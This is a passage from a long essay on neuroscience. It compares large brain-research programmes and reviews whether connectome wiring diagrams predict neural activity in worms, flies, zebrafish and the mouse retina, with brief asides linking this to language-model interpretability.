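Uncertainty also affects how scientists apply for money. On 31 August 2026 NIH announced grants of around $1 million a year for teams of three to six investigators to study brain circuits, and gave them 38 days to apply. A former recipient told The Transmitter that "a month is crazy" (*Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative*, 2026). Teams that already work together can probably meet the deadline, but people who still need to find partners and agree on a plan will struggle. The Senate Appropriations Committee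 tells agencies to allow at least 60 days for most grants where practicable, in its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.

### One target or many tools

The BRAIN Initiative avoided a public revolt and produced tools that laboratories around the world now use, while the HBP had to replace its leaders within two years. This contrast seems to favour open competition over central direction. John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative at NIH, told *Nature* that "big science is not always about moonshots", especially when nobody is sure of the steps towards the goal.

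But the two programmes differed in much more than design. The BRAIN Initiative received about $2.45 billion in fiscal years 2022 to 2026 alone, roughly four times what the HBP had in its whole ten years, so its budget could absorb many failed projects. Their designs were also more alike than they seem, because laboratories in the HBP competed for grants at each phase, and the BRAIN Initiative runs some large coordinated projects.

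Critics also judge the HBP by its most ambitious aim, but usually judge the BRAIN Initiative by its tools. Yet *BRAIN 2025* expressed the hope that those tools would eventually show how patterns of neural activity produce thought and behaviour. Nobody has shown this for a human or mouse brain. If the HBP failed because it did not explain the brain, the BRAIN Initiative has so far failed too. Its interim promises were wiser, which made it much easier to call a success.

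Comparing the HBP before and after 2015 avoids some of these problems. The funder and many of the laboratories stayed the same, but the later project had broader leadership and more concrete aims. Most of the results its defenders now cite come from the later years. This is still weak evidence that the changes helped, since large projects usually produce more as they mature, and the HBP had to spend its first years hiring people and building software.

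Large programmes can deliver goals set in advance, and neither case shows otherwise. The Human Genome Project did, and so did MICrONS when it mapped its cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Both teams already had a method that worked on a smaller scale, and could say what a finished map would contain. Markram had neither. He could simulate a small piece of rat cortex only by guessing most of its connections, and nobody had agreed on what a simulated human brain would have to do to count as one. Ho's prediction for 2028 has the second problem too, because interpretability researchers have no agreed test for when they have fully decoded a network.

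## Whether a complete wiring diagram predicts neural activity

Markram's team had to guess most of the connections in its simulated rat cortex, so wrong guesses could explain a mismatch with a real brain. People who simulate worms and flies now have nearly complete wiring diagrams, so they can test whether real wiring is enough to predict what neurons do. This test is close to the first of Jain and Lichtman's benchmarks for understanding a circuit. So far, predictions from wiring have been poor in the worm and surprisingly good in parts of the fly.

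### The worm's signals and its wiring

The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest case because it has only about 300 neurons, each recognisable from one animal to the next. Its original 1986 wiring diagram was incomplete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's underside, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming that some traced neurons were typical of others. Biologists have since mapped several more worms but still cannot fully explain the animal's behaviour.

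Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons. They bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a laser and used calcium imaging to record the others in the head. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many of the remaining pairs were too variable to classify either way.

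The wiring partly predicted the results. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to pass signals than neurons several steps apart. But for a large fraction of directly connected pairs, the team showed that the second neuron did not respond.

A signal can also reach a neuron through intermediaries, so comparing responses with direct connections alone would be unfair. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, inferred from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and made standard assumptions about timing. They then stimulated the simulated neurons and scored the predicted responses against the measured ones with

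*R*² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect simulation would score 1. Someone who predicted the average response for every pair would score 0. The worm simulation scored below 0.

The simulation might have had the wrong connection strengths. It might also have had the wrong signs, because gene expression can be misleading about whether a connection excites or inhibits. For example, one of the worm's sensory neurons, AFD, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY but excites it, because it also releases a different chemical. So the team let a program choose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, with the single constraint that it could not add connections missing from the wiring diagram. The fit improved but was still poor. This is the strongest evidence against relying on the wiring diagram, because it suggests that better measurements of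 the synapses would not have been enough.

This is partly because neurons also signal outside synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, some in less than a second. In the same month, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) published a separate map of neuropeptide signalling, *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*.

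Even in the mutants, whose signals matched the wiring better, the match was poor. The rest of the mismatch could come from the simulation's assumptions about timing, from changes in the worm's internal state, or from the experiment itself. The worms were immobilised during recording, and the genetic changes had made them sluggish. When free to move, they travelled at about 0.02 millimetres a second after being given the drug that switches on the light-sensitive proteins, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The results therefore don't justify concluding that the wiring predicts almost nothing about a healthy worm.

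Randi and colleagues also recorded other worms without stimulating them and looked at which neurons tended to be active together. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the simulation did somewhat better, and a model built from the measured signals did best. Other modellers can now test their models against the measured map. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core set of neurons that control movement, stimulates them one at a time, and compares the results with the map.

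### One neuron, two very different activities

Wiring would leave activity uncertain even if neurons signalled only through synapses. Imagine a single neuron that excites itself through a connection of strength *w* = 0.5. It also receives an outside input *h*, and it multiplies its total input by a gain *g*, which is how strongly it responds. Its activity *x* settles where

*x* = *g*(*h* + *wx*)

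which rearranges to

*x* = *gh* / (1 − *gw*)

If the gain is 1, the neuron settles at 2*h*. If the gain is 1.8, it settles at 18*h*, nine times as high, even though the wiring is identical. If the gain is 2, the activity grows without limit. Small errors also matter more as the gain approaches 2. A 1 percent error in the gain changes the activity by about 2 percent when *g* = 1, but by about 10 percent when *g* = 1.8. Electron microscopy does not reveal the gain, and brains contain many loops of this kind, usually running through several neurons.

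An experimenter who knows this neuron's input can calculate its gain from a single recording of its activity, as *x* / (*h* + *wx*). In a network of thousands of neurons with different gains, it might seem necessary to record every neuron.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar have studied how many neurons must be recorded to predict a network's activity from its wiring diagram. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* summarises the theoretical position: a fixed wiring diagram often permits many different patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which one is correct. This makes sense, because a wrong gain in an unrecorded neuron also changes the input to the recorded ones. The result is encouraging for researchers who have a connectome but can record only some of its neurons.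 But recordings can only determine the unknowns that a model includes, so a simulation of the worm without neuropeptides would be wrong even if all its gains were right.

### A fly model trained to see motion

Knowing what a circuit is for can also narrow down the unknown properties. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tried this on the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They had wiring for only small pieces of the circuit, but it repeats across the fly's field of view, so they joined the pieces and copied the result 721 times. Their model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

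In the model, the input that neuron *i* receives from neuron *j* is

*α* × *σ* × *N* × *f*(*V*)

*N*, the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, comes from the wiring diagram. The sign *σ*, which is +1 for an excitatory connection and −1 for an inhibitory one, comes mostly from gene expression. *V* is the voltage of neuron *j*, and *f*(*V*) is its output, which is zero below a threshold. The unknown *α* is the strength of one synapse, which the team assumed to be the same wherever the same two types connect. Each type also has an unknown resting voltage and response speed, bringing the total to 734 unknowns. Without the wiring diagram there would have been about three million, even if all the neurons of a type shared their properties.

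To find the 734 numbers, the team showed the model clips from an animated film and trained it to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A second, small network translated the model's activity into this estimate. The small network received only one instant of that activity at a time, so the fly model had to detect the motion. The training used no recordings from neurons.

The team trained 50 models and compared the ten best at the task with the results of 26 published studies of real flies. Some cells in the fly's visual system respond when light gets brighter (ON) and others when it gets darker (OFF). Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types, counting two parts of one large cell separately. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the model with the lowest task error was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and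 T5 cells, the fly's known motion detectors, detect motion and that the cells supplying them do not.

### What the training added

Lappalainen and colleagues first wrote in their abstract that they could predict activity "with only measurements of the connectivity". According to the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a referee called this incorrect because the team had also given the model information about what the circuit computes. In the final version, they wrote that the model predicts the activity behind "a specified neural computation". In response to another referee's questions, the team trained further models with some of the information removed to find out what each kind of information contributes.

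| What the model had | ON or OFF preference | Whether a cell detects motion | Which direction it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and signs, trained on motion | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring and signs, random values for the unknowns | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Connections between individual cells and signs, but no synapse counts, trained on motion | Good | Good | Poor |
| Signs and which cell types connect, but not which individual cells, trained on motion | Good | Poor | Poor |

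So the perfect score on 32 cell types comes mostly from the signs of the connections and little from the training. Light makes the fly's photoreceptors inhibit the next cells in line, so those cells respond more to darkness, and each further inhibitory connection reverses the response again. Detecting motion is harder because it depends on timing. A T4 cell receives fast excitation, and slower inhibition from one side. Movement in one direction excites the cell before the inhibition arrives, while movement in the other direction makes both arrive together and largely cancel. Response speeds are among the 734 numbers that the wiring doesn't show and the model had to learn in training.

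The model's predictions depended on training it for the right task. When a referee asked about a different task, the team trained a version to reproduce its own input, and it predicted the cells' responses no better than a model with random values. A connectome of a circuit whose purpose nobody knows would therefore be much harder to use in this way, which fits the argument of Krakauer and colleagues that researchers should study behaviour before mechanism. But the results also support the case for mapping, because the same motion task was no longer enough to find the motion detectors when the team withheld the individual connections.

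Models with the right wiring, trained on the right task, still did not all predict the same activity. In real flies, T4c responds to upward motion, but the 50 trained models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. The correct group had the lowest average task error, but its 5.297 was less than half a percent below the next group's 5.316, and the third group's was 5.357. One recording from a T4c cell would be enough to choose the correct group reliably, and would also settle the ON or OFF preferences of two of the cells that provide its input.

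The agreement with 26 studies is impressive, but it is slightly weaker evidence than correct predictions of future experiments would be, because the results were already public and the team made some choices after seeing a mismatch. A referee pointed out that two well-studied cell types had the wrong shape of response in the best single model. The team then switched to an average over the best-performing group of models, which gave the right shape. Its reasons were sensible, and it did not fit the 734 parameters to the recordings, but choices like this tend to increase the agreement.

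The boldest new prediction is that the cell type TmY3 may detect motion independently of T4 and T5. Two referees wanted an experiment to test this. The team replied that its laboratories were purely computational. It added that, according to a colleague, there were hints of motion sensitivity in unpublished work, but the whole picture was more complicated.

It is also unclear how well the method will work on other circuits. One referee noted that this circuit is repetitive, specialised and unusually well studied. The method also needs a good catalogue of cell types, because when the team merged the 64 types into three groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the model did about as badly as one with random values.

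A wiring diagram may predict activity better when the wiring is sparse. In a separate simulation, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, copied only the wiring and the sign of each connection, and trained the copies on the same task. The activity of matching neurons correlated at 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections were present, but at only 0.38 when 80 percent were. A referee objected that neurons in a dense network are hard to tell apart by their connections, so the low correlation might only reflect mismatched neurons. The team replied that its comparison assumed researchers could identify each neuron, and that in real brains they can also use shape and gene expression. Either way, real brains are sparsely wired, so this obstacle may be smaller for them than for most artificial networks.

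### Simulating the whole fly brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire connectome of a whole female fly brain, without training the model. All the neurons follow the same simple rule. Each one rests at −52 millivolts and spikes if its voltage reaches −45. When it spikes, it raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Software had predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The only free parameter is how much one synapse changes the voltage.

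The simulated fly brain is silent until someone activates part of it. Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons that taste sugar, and a motor neuron called MN9, which helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed, fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100. This control shows that the response depends on the fly's actual wiring and wouldn't spread through just any network of that size.

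To find the neurons responsible, the researchers activated each of the 200 neurons in the model that responded most to sugar, and separately silenced each one while the sugar neurons were active. Activating any one of 47 neurons could trigger MN9, and 14 of those were also needed for its normal response. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can trigger MN9. It was less accurate in predicting which types the fly needs, identifying three out of five.

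These comparisons use known results, but Shiu and colleagues also tested the model with new experiments. In the largest, they activated 106 cell types in the fly's feeding centre with light. The model predicted that 11 of these types would trigger MN9, and 10 of the 11 made flies extend the proboscis. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would not trigger MN9 also made flies extend it.

The model correctly predicted whether a cell type is involved in extending the proboscis in 101 of 106 cases, or 95 percent. Most of the cell types aren't involved, so predicting "no" every time would have been right 87 percent of the time. The model's positive predictions are more informative than its overall accuracy. Ten of the 11 were correct, and they identified 10 of the 14 cell types that are involved.

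Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of the 164 predictions they could check were correct. Without the large screen, which contained many easy negatives, the share is 84 percent, which is still very good for a model with one free parameter.

Some of the successful predictions would have been hard to guess. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons, which respond to low concentrations of salt, signaled a taste that attracts flies. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but less strongly than bitter taste does. When the team activated them in real flies, the flies responded less to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar. Activating the bitter neurons stopped the response to both.

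A test on grooming shows why it helps to simulate the whole network. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same neuron in a grooming circuit, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate that neuron, and calcium imaging confirmed this. The direct connections alone would have suggested that both groups activate it, but the second group also seems to excite three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. Nobody had tested that explanation in a fly.

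The fly model's neurons are silent by default, so it can't represent a neuron that works by switching off inhibition. This probably explains why it was wrong about a cell type called Phantom. It was also wrong about Usnea, which turned out to depend on a gene for processing neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever neuropeptides matter, and they cite the worm atlas as a reason. Their success is therefore compatible with the failure to predict the worm's neural activity from its wiring. They mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short pathways from a sense to a muscle, while Randi and colleagues scored the size of the response between every pair of neurons they could measure. The fly model might do much worse if it were scored the same way.

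The *Peer Review File* roughly estimates how many unknowns the more elaborate method would involve for a whole fly brain. A network of about 130,000 neurons would need some 17 billion connection strengths without a wiring diagram, but the connectome and about 4,200 cell types reduce the number of unknowns to 38,835. The difficulty is choosing a task, because a whole brain has more than one.

Lappalainen and colleagues also look forward to models that join a simulated brain to a simulated body. But people can train a controller to move an artificial body without any connectome. A simulated fly that walks and feeds realistically is therefore evidence about the wiring only if it fails when someone shuffles its connections, as Shiu's model did, and if silencing a neuron has the same effect as in a real fly.

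### Forecasting a zebrafish brain

The worm and fly studies compared wiring from one animal with activity from others. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (*ZAPBench*, 2025) are collecting both from a single larval zebrafish, which is transparent, so a microscope can record nearly its whole brain at once. They recorded 71,721 neurons for two hours while the fish responded to nine kinds of visual scene, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. In March 2025, specialists were still proofreading the wiring.

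ZAPBench is a public test of how well a program can forecast this activity. The program receives either a few seconds or about four minutes of recordings and must predict the next 30 seconds of every neuron's activity. The score is the average gap between the forecast and the actual activity. One of the simple methods used for comparison predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The programs that Lueckmann and colleagues tried generally did better than these simple methods, but left room for improvement. The best overall worked on the three-dimensional video. Programs that worked on a separate trace for each neuron seemed to make little use of other neurons' activity, which a wiring diagram should help them use.

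None of these programs has used the wiring yet, so they provide a baseline. If a program with the fish's connectome forecasts better than the best program without it, the wiring contains information that the recordings did not supply. If it doesn't, two hours of recordings may already contain most of what the wiring could add, at least for scenes like the ones the fish saw. Researchers will also be able to try the same comparison on the MICrONS mouse, but only for a small piece of its brain.

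A forecast of neural activity could be accurate without explaining that activity. Lueckmann and colleagues deliberately began with "black box" models chosen for accuracy, and they invite others to try interpretable models.

### What is left to do when the weights are known

Computing neural activity is hard in these projects but trivial in a language model, which has no unknown gains to estimate. Interpretability researchers start with the kind of activity that Lappalainen and Shiu were trying to produce, and have to explain it.

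Shiu's study is a good example of that later step. Its useful result was a list of 14 neurons that respond to sugar, can trigger feeding and are needed for it. The firing rates of the 127,400 simulated neurons were not an explanation by themselves. The team could find the 14 because it already knew which neurons taste sugar and which one moves the proboscis. A researcher who wants to explain how a language model answers a factual question also has a known input and output, but someone looking for deception has no agreed end point to trace back from.

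The three groups of T4c models are a reason to be cautious about methods that explain a network by training an imitation of it. Those models had the same wiring and almost the same task performance, yet one group detected upward motion with the cell that another used for downward motion. The transcoders used in attribution graphs are also imitations. They can reproduce the output of a model's MLPs but may compute that output differently, and adding back the remaining error makes the outputs match without removing any difference in how they are computed.

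Researchers can check a graph's predictions by changing a feature in the original model, as Ameisen and colleagues do. Following the worm atlas, they could make the test tougher by changing a large random sample of features, measuring the effect on all the others, and scoring every prediction together, including those for uninteresting pairs. A graph that scored below zero, as the worm simulation did, would be less useful than guessing the average effect every time.

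## What connectomics found in the retina and the fly's compass

The worm simulation failed a broad test that scored every measurable pair of neurons at once. Wiring has explained more when researchers asked a narrow question about one circuit. The best cases are the circuits that detect the direction of motion in the mouse retina and those that track heading in the fly. Theorists had proposed mechanisms for both long before anyone could check whether the required connections existed.

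### Direction selectivity before the map

Light receptors in the retina pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them on to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. In the 1960s, researchers found rabbit ganglion cells that fire strongly when something moves in one direction (the cell's preferred direction) and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way (the null direction). Light receptors have no such preference, so the retina must compute direction somewhere between them and the ganglion cells' output.

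Horace Barlow and William Levick, who studied these cells, favoured the explanation that motion in the null direction triggers inhibition early enough to cancel the ganglion cell's response. Biologists later traced most of this inhibition to the starburst amacrine cell, a neuron with no axon that sends its output from the outer third of its dendrites, which spread out in all directions. Each dendrite responds more to motion away from the cell body than towards it, so different sides of one starburst cell prefer different directions.

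By 2011, recordings from pairs of cells had shown that a starburst cell inhibits a ganglion cell more strongly if it sits on the null side, the side from which null-direction motion arrives. Nobody knew whether starburst cells on that side made more synapses or stronger ones, and light microscope studies contradicted each other. It was also unclear whether the position of the starburst cell mattered or the direction of the individual dendrite. Some theorists thought inhibition was only part of the explanation. Starburst cells also release acetylcholine, which excites ganglion cells, so they might excite them during preferred motion as well as inhibit them during null motion.

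### Recording first, then tracing

In *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina* (2011), Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk had to record ganglion cells' activity before tracing them, because a cell's shape does not reveal its preferred direction of motion. They filmed calcium signals from 634 cells in a mouse retina while bars of light crossed it in eight directions, and found 25 direction-selective cells of the kind they wanted. Then they fixed the tissue, imaged a block about a third of a millimetre across with an electron microscope, and used blood vessels as landmarks to find the same cells.

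The team traced only six of the 25 ganglion cells, along with 24 starburst cells, about 11 percent of the starburst cells in the block. The traced cells came within 1.5 micrometres of each other at 9,260 places. At 831 of these, a swelling on a starburst dendrite wrapped around the ganglion cell, as it would at a synapse. At another 2,650, the cells only touched. The stain left the insides of cells blank, so the team had to recognise synapses by shape. It checked 43 contacts with the wrapped shape in a second, conventionally stained retina, and all had the internal structure of a synapse.

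Starburst cells on the null side supplied 524 of the 831 synapses, nearly 13 times as many as the 41 from cells on the preferred side. Cells in between supplied the rest. So the stronger inhibition comes at least partly from a larger number of synapses.

The direction of the dendrite also mattered. When a starburst cell lay off to one side, about three-quarters of its synapses were on dendrites that pointed closer to the null direction than the straight line between the two cell bodies did. Contacts overall, including touches without a synapse, showed no such bias. The Blue Brain team's rule, which placed synapses by how close cells came to each other, would have missed this pattern.

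The wiring explains why the inhibition depends on direction. A ganglion cell that prefers northward motion receives most of its starburst synapses from dendrites that point south. A bar moving south travels outward along those dendrites, so they respond strongly and inhibit the ganglion cell. A bar moving north travels inward along the same dendrites, which respond weakly, so the ganglion cell can fire.

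Briggman and colleagues also argued against the simplest version of the push-pull idea, because it needs synapses from dendrites that point in the preferred direction, and they found very few. They could not explain what acetylcholine does instead. Starburst cells on any side of the ganglion cell can excite it, and a decade later *Rapid multi-directed cholinergic transmission in the central nervous system* still called it a mystery how lopsided wiring produces such even excitation.

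The retina can also detect direction in another way. Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, made starburst dendrites respond equally to both directions, and the ganglion cells remained direction-selective. They attribute this to differences in when excitation and inhibition reach the ganglion cell, which arise because the two kinds of starburst synapse are arranged differently. On this account, the wiring can produce direction selectivity even without directional dendrites.

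### Why a starburst dendrite prefers outward motion

If ganglion cells get much of their selectivity from starburst dendrites, the dendrites' own selectivity also needs explaining. *Analogous Convergence of Sustained and Transient Inputs in Parallel On and Off Pathways for Retinal Motion Computation* sorts the proposed explanations by whether they rely on excitation or inhibition, and by whether the asymmetry lies in the wiring or in the dendrite's own electrical properties.

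Kim, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina*, proposed that direction selectivity originates in the excitatory wiring. They reused Briggman and colleagues' images. Paid staff traced some cells, and volunteers traced others by playing EyeWire, an online game in which players colour in neurons slice by slice. More than 100,000 people registered, but the top 100 players did about half the work.

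The team reconstructed 79 starburst cells and the axons of 195 bipolar cells, and sorted the bipolar cells into five types. Type 2 mostly touched starburst dendrites near the cell body, and type 3a touched them further out. Other laboratories had already found that type 2 responds 50 to 100 milliseconds later than type 3a.

Suppose the slow input and the fast input are a distance *d* apart on the dendrite, and the slow one lags by a time *L*. For something moving at speed *v*, the gap between the arrival of the two signals is

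outward: |*d*/*v* − *L*|

inward: *d*/*v* + *L*

If *d* is 0.05 millimetres and *L* is 0.1 seconds, the two signals from an object moving outward at 0.5 millimetres a second arrive together and add up to a large response. If the object moves inward at the same speed, they arrive 0.2 seconds apart. Jeffress's theory of how brains locate sounds uses delays in much the same way.

The images Kim and colleagues used did not show synapses clearly, so they had measured how much surface the cells shared instead. Ding, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina*, traced four starburst cells in a retina with visible synapses. They found that type 2 inputs overlapped with type 3a inputs, which would weaken the effect. Inputs from another type of bipolar cell, type 1, were better separated from type 3a, so a version of the idea could still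 hold. In starburst cells that respond to light getting brighter, the inputs near the cell body came from a type that earlier recordings had found to respond only briefly, the opposite of what the mechanism requires.

Wiring data could not settle this because the argument was now about timing. Two later groups measured the timing with a protein that glows when it binds glutamate, the chemical that bipolar cells release.

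- Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity*, found that inputs near the cell body lasted longer than those further out, as the proposal requires, although both started at about the same time. In their simulation, the difference helped mainly below 0.5 millimetres a second, while real starburst dendrites tell directions apart at speeds up to about 2.
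- Gaynes, Budoff and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells*, found that the inputs slowest to respond to a flash were the quickest to respond to a moving bar. These inputs collect light from a wider area, so they detect the bar sooner. The lags that Kim and colleagues relied on came from stationary stimuli.

Gaynes and colleagues then put the measured inputs into a simulated starburst cell and scored its preference for outward motion, with zero meaning no preference. With the best arrangements of these inputs, the scores were 17 and 21 percent for the two kinds of starburst cell. They were 5 and 7 percent when all the inputs were identical, and 37 percent when the inputs were invented to suit the task. The arrangement that Kim and colleagues found therefore probably helps, but other mechanisms must account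 for much of the preference. Researchers got a clear answer about inhibition from the retina's wiring, but only a promising hypothesis about excitation.

The second retina also produced a result nobody was looking for. Ding and colleagues found that starburst cells in mice inhibit each other close to the cell body, whereas in rabbits they do so near the tips of their dendrites. A mouse's eye is about a fifth as wide as a rabbit's, so the image of the same moving object crosses its retina about five times more slowly. In simulations, the rabbit arrangement worked poorly at low speeds, while the mouse arrangement kept working down to 0.1 millimetres a second. Recordings from mouse cells confirmed the prediction for mice.

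### The ring attractor

A fly walking in the dark keeps track of which way it is facing, so its brain must store a heading and update it at each turn. Several decades ago, theorists trying to explain similar abilities in mammals proposed a network called a ring attractor.

Each neuron in the ring represents one heading. Neurons with similar headings excite each other and, usually through other cells, inhibit the rest. A cluster of active neurons, called a bump, therefore sustains itself and suppresses other clusters. An attractor is a state that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. This network has one such state for every position of the bump, so it can hold any heading without further input.

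Nobody has yet been able to measure the connections between the equivalent neurons in mammals, according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons*. The fly offered a better chance of measuring them. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman, at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, imaged a bump of activity in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the fly's central complex, a region involved in navigation and sleep. According to the summary of their results in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model of the Entire Protocerebral Bridge* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017), the bump followed a landmark and persisted without one. When the fly saw two landmarks, the bump locked onto one and only occasionally switched.

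This behaviour fits a ring attractor but leaves open how the neurons inhibit each other. Each neuron might inhibit all the others equally, or mostly those opposite it. In the second case, if inhibition is proportional to 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between two headings, it is twice as strong at 180 degrees as at 90. Jayaraman's group tested this by using a laser to create a new bump in place of the old one. Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) reports that this took the same laser power whether the new bump was 90 or 180 degrees from the old one, which favoured equal inhibition.

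The bump also has to move when the fly turns. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* proposed a mechanism from the shapes of two sets of neurons:

1. Compass neurons carry the bump from the ellipsoid body to the protocerebral bridge, a handlebar-shaped structure, which ends up with one copy in its left half and another in its right.
2. A second set of neurons carries both copies back to the ring. Those from the left half connect slightly clockwise of where the bump started, and those from the right half slightly anticlockwise.
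3. While the fly faces one way, the two sides balance and the bump stays put.
4. When the fly turns, signals about the turn make one side more active than the other, and the bump shifts in that side's direction until the turn ends.

### What the fly's wiring confirmed and added

Anatomists had long known the outlines of this region. *Mapping the fly's 'brain in the brain'* (Heinze, 2021) describes a 1976 atlas of the housefly brain that already showed intricate patterns of projections. But most models of the compass relied on connections inferred from where neurons overlapped under a light microscope. In *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018) improved on this by stimulating one cell type and recording from another, for 70 pairs of types. With that method, it is hard to tell a direct connection from one that runs through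 a third cell.

Modellers could also adjust whatever they didn't know. *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion in the insect central complex* chose the strength of local excitation to make the simulated bump about as wide as the real one, roughly 82 degrees. The matching width is therefore not evidence that the real circuit has those excitatory connections.

In 2020 Jayaraman's group published the wiring of a small set of compass neurons, which it had traced in images of a whole fly brain. The group found the connections that theorists had proposed for maintaining the bump in darkness, shifting it during turns and tying it to landmarks. It also found that many branches both send and receive signals. The theory had not predicted this arrangement, which creates extra loops.

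Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, then analysed all roughly 3,000 neurons in the central complex using the hemibrain, a general-purpose map of about 25,000 neurons in the middle of a fly's brain. In the protocerebral bridge they found interneurons whose connections seem to shape the bump into a sine wave. Larry Abbott, a theorist at Columbia University, said in the Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome* that theorists had probably assumed a sine pattern only to make the mathematics easy. He called the match "the theorist's dream come true".

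The earlier laser test had pointed to equal inhibition rather than a sine pattern. Both findings could be right, because the laser measured the combined effect of every inhibitory path, while the sine pattern belongs to one set of interneurons. The map is also evidence against many of the detailed models. *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics* describes earlier models as too simplified to be compatible with the real wiring. The evidence still supports a ring, but researchers haven't yet worked out exactly how it operates.

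The most interesting new idea concerned what a fly could do with sine waves. A fly does not always travel the way it faces, since it can walk sideways or drift in the wind. To find its direction of travel, it has to combine its heading with its movement relative to its own body. A sine wave of activity across a row of neurons can represent an arrow, with the height of the wave as the arrow's length and the position of the peak as its direction. Adding two such waves neuron by neuron gives the wave for the two arrows laid end to end:

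*A*₁ cos(*θ* − *φ*₁) + *A*₂ cos(*θ* − *φ*₂) = *A* cos(*θ* − *φ*)

Here *θ* is the direction each neuron stands for, the *A*s are the heights and the *φ*s are the positions of the peaks.

Hulse and colleagues found connections suited to this kind of sum in the fan-shaped body, another part of the central complex. Copies of the compass bump arrive there from the two halves of the bridge, shifted in opposite directions, and signals about the fly's movement may raise or lower each copy separately. If the shifts are 45 degrees and both copies are equally tall, their sum peaks at the fly's heading, but if the copy shifted to the right is three times as tall as the other, the sum peaks about 27 degrees to the right of the heading.

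In 2022, groups led by Gaby Maimon at Rockefeller University and Rachel Wilson at Harvard published recordings that support this scheme. They found neurons in the fan-shaped body that follow the fly's direction of travel instead of its heading. Four input bumps change height as the fly moves, one pair for forward travel and the other for backward travel. This is the best evidence here that a map can lead researchers beyond their starting theory, because the ring attractor alone did not include this calculation.

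Much of what Hulse and colleagues describe is still hypothesis, including new pathways that may control sleep. Like other wiring maps, theirs omits neuropeptide signalling, which is common in the central complex. It also cuts off some neurons at its edges.

### Which strategy gets the credit

The retina study seems to be strong evidence for starting from a question. Briggman and colleagues knew which explanations they wanted to distinguish, recorded the cells they needed, and traced about 30 neurons. A complete map of the same block without the recordings would have shown the lopsided wiring but not which direction each ganglion cell preferred.

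But their electron microscope had imaged everything in the block, and *New insights into retinal circuits through EM connectomics* describes how other researchers used the same images to study bipolar cells. Research on the compass relied even more on data collected for general use. Even the small 2020 study used images of a whole brain. Proofreading the hemibrain took an estimated 50 person-years, which would have been hard to justify for the compass alone. By the time of the Simons Foundation article, the hemibrain had more than 1,700 registered users, some of whom had found an unexpected visual pathway in the mushroom body, which mainly handles smells.

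Viren Jain, who worked on the hemibrain, told the Simons Foundation that fly biologists, unlike the first users of the worm connectome, already had questions they wanted to answer with the data. In both cases, broad imaging seems to have been useful because other people could reuse the images, and the explanations seem to have come from researchers who knew what to look for. Proofreading costs more than any other step, so a team can get much of the benefit of both strategies by imaging a large volume and tracing only the neurons relevant to its question.

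Two famous successes can't show how often either strategy works, because people remember them for having succeeded. They are more useful for identifying what made success possible. Four conditions held in both:

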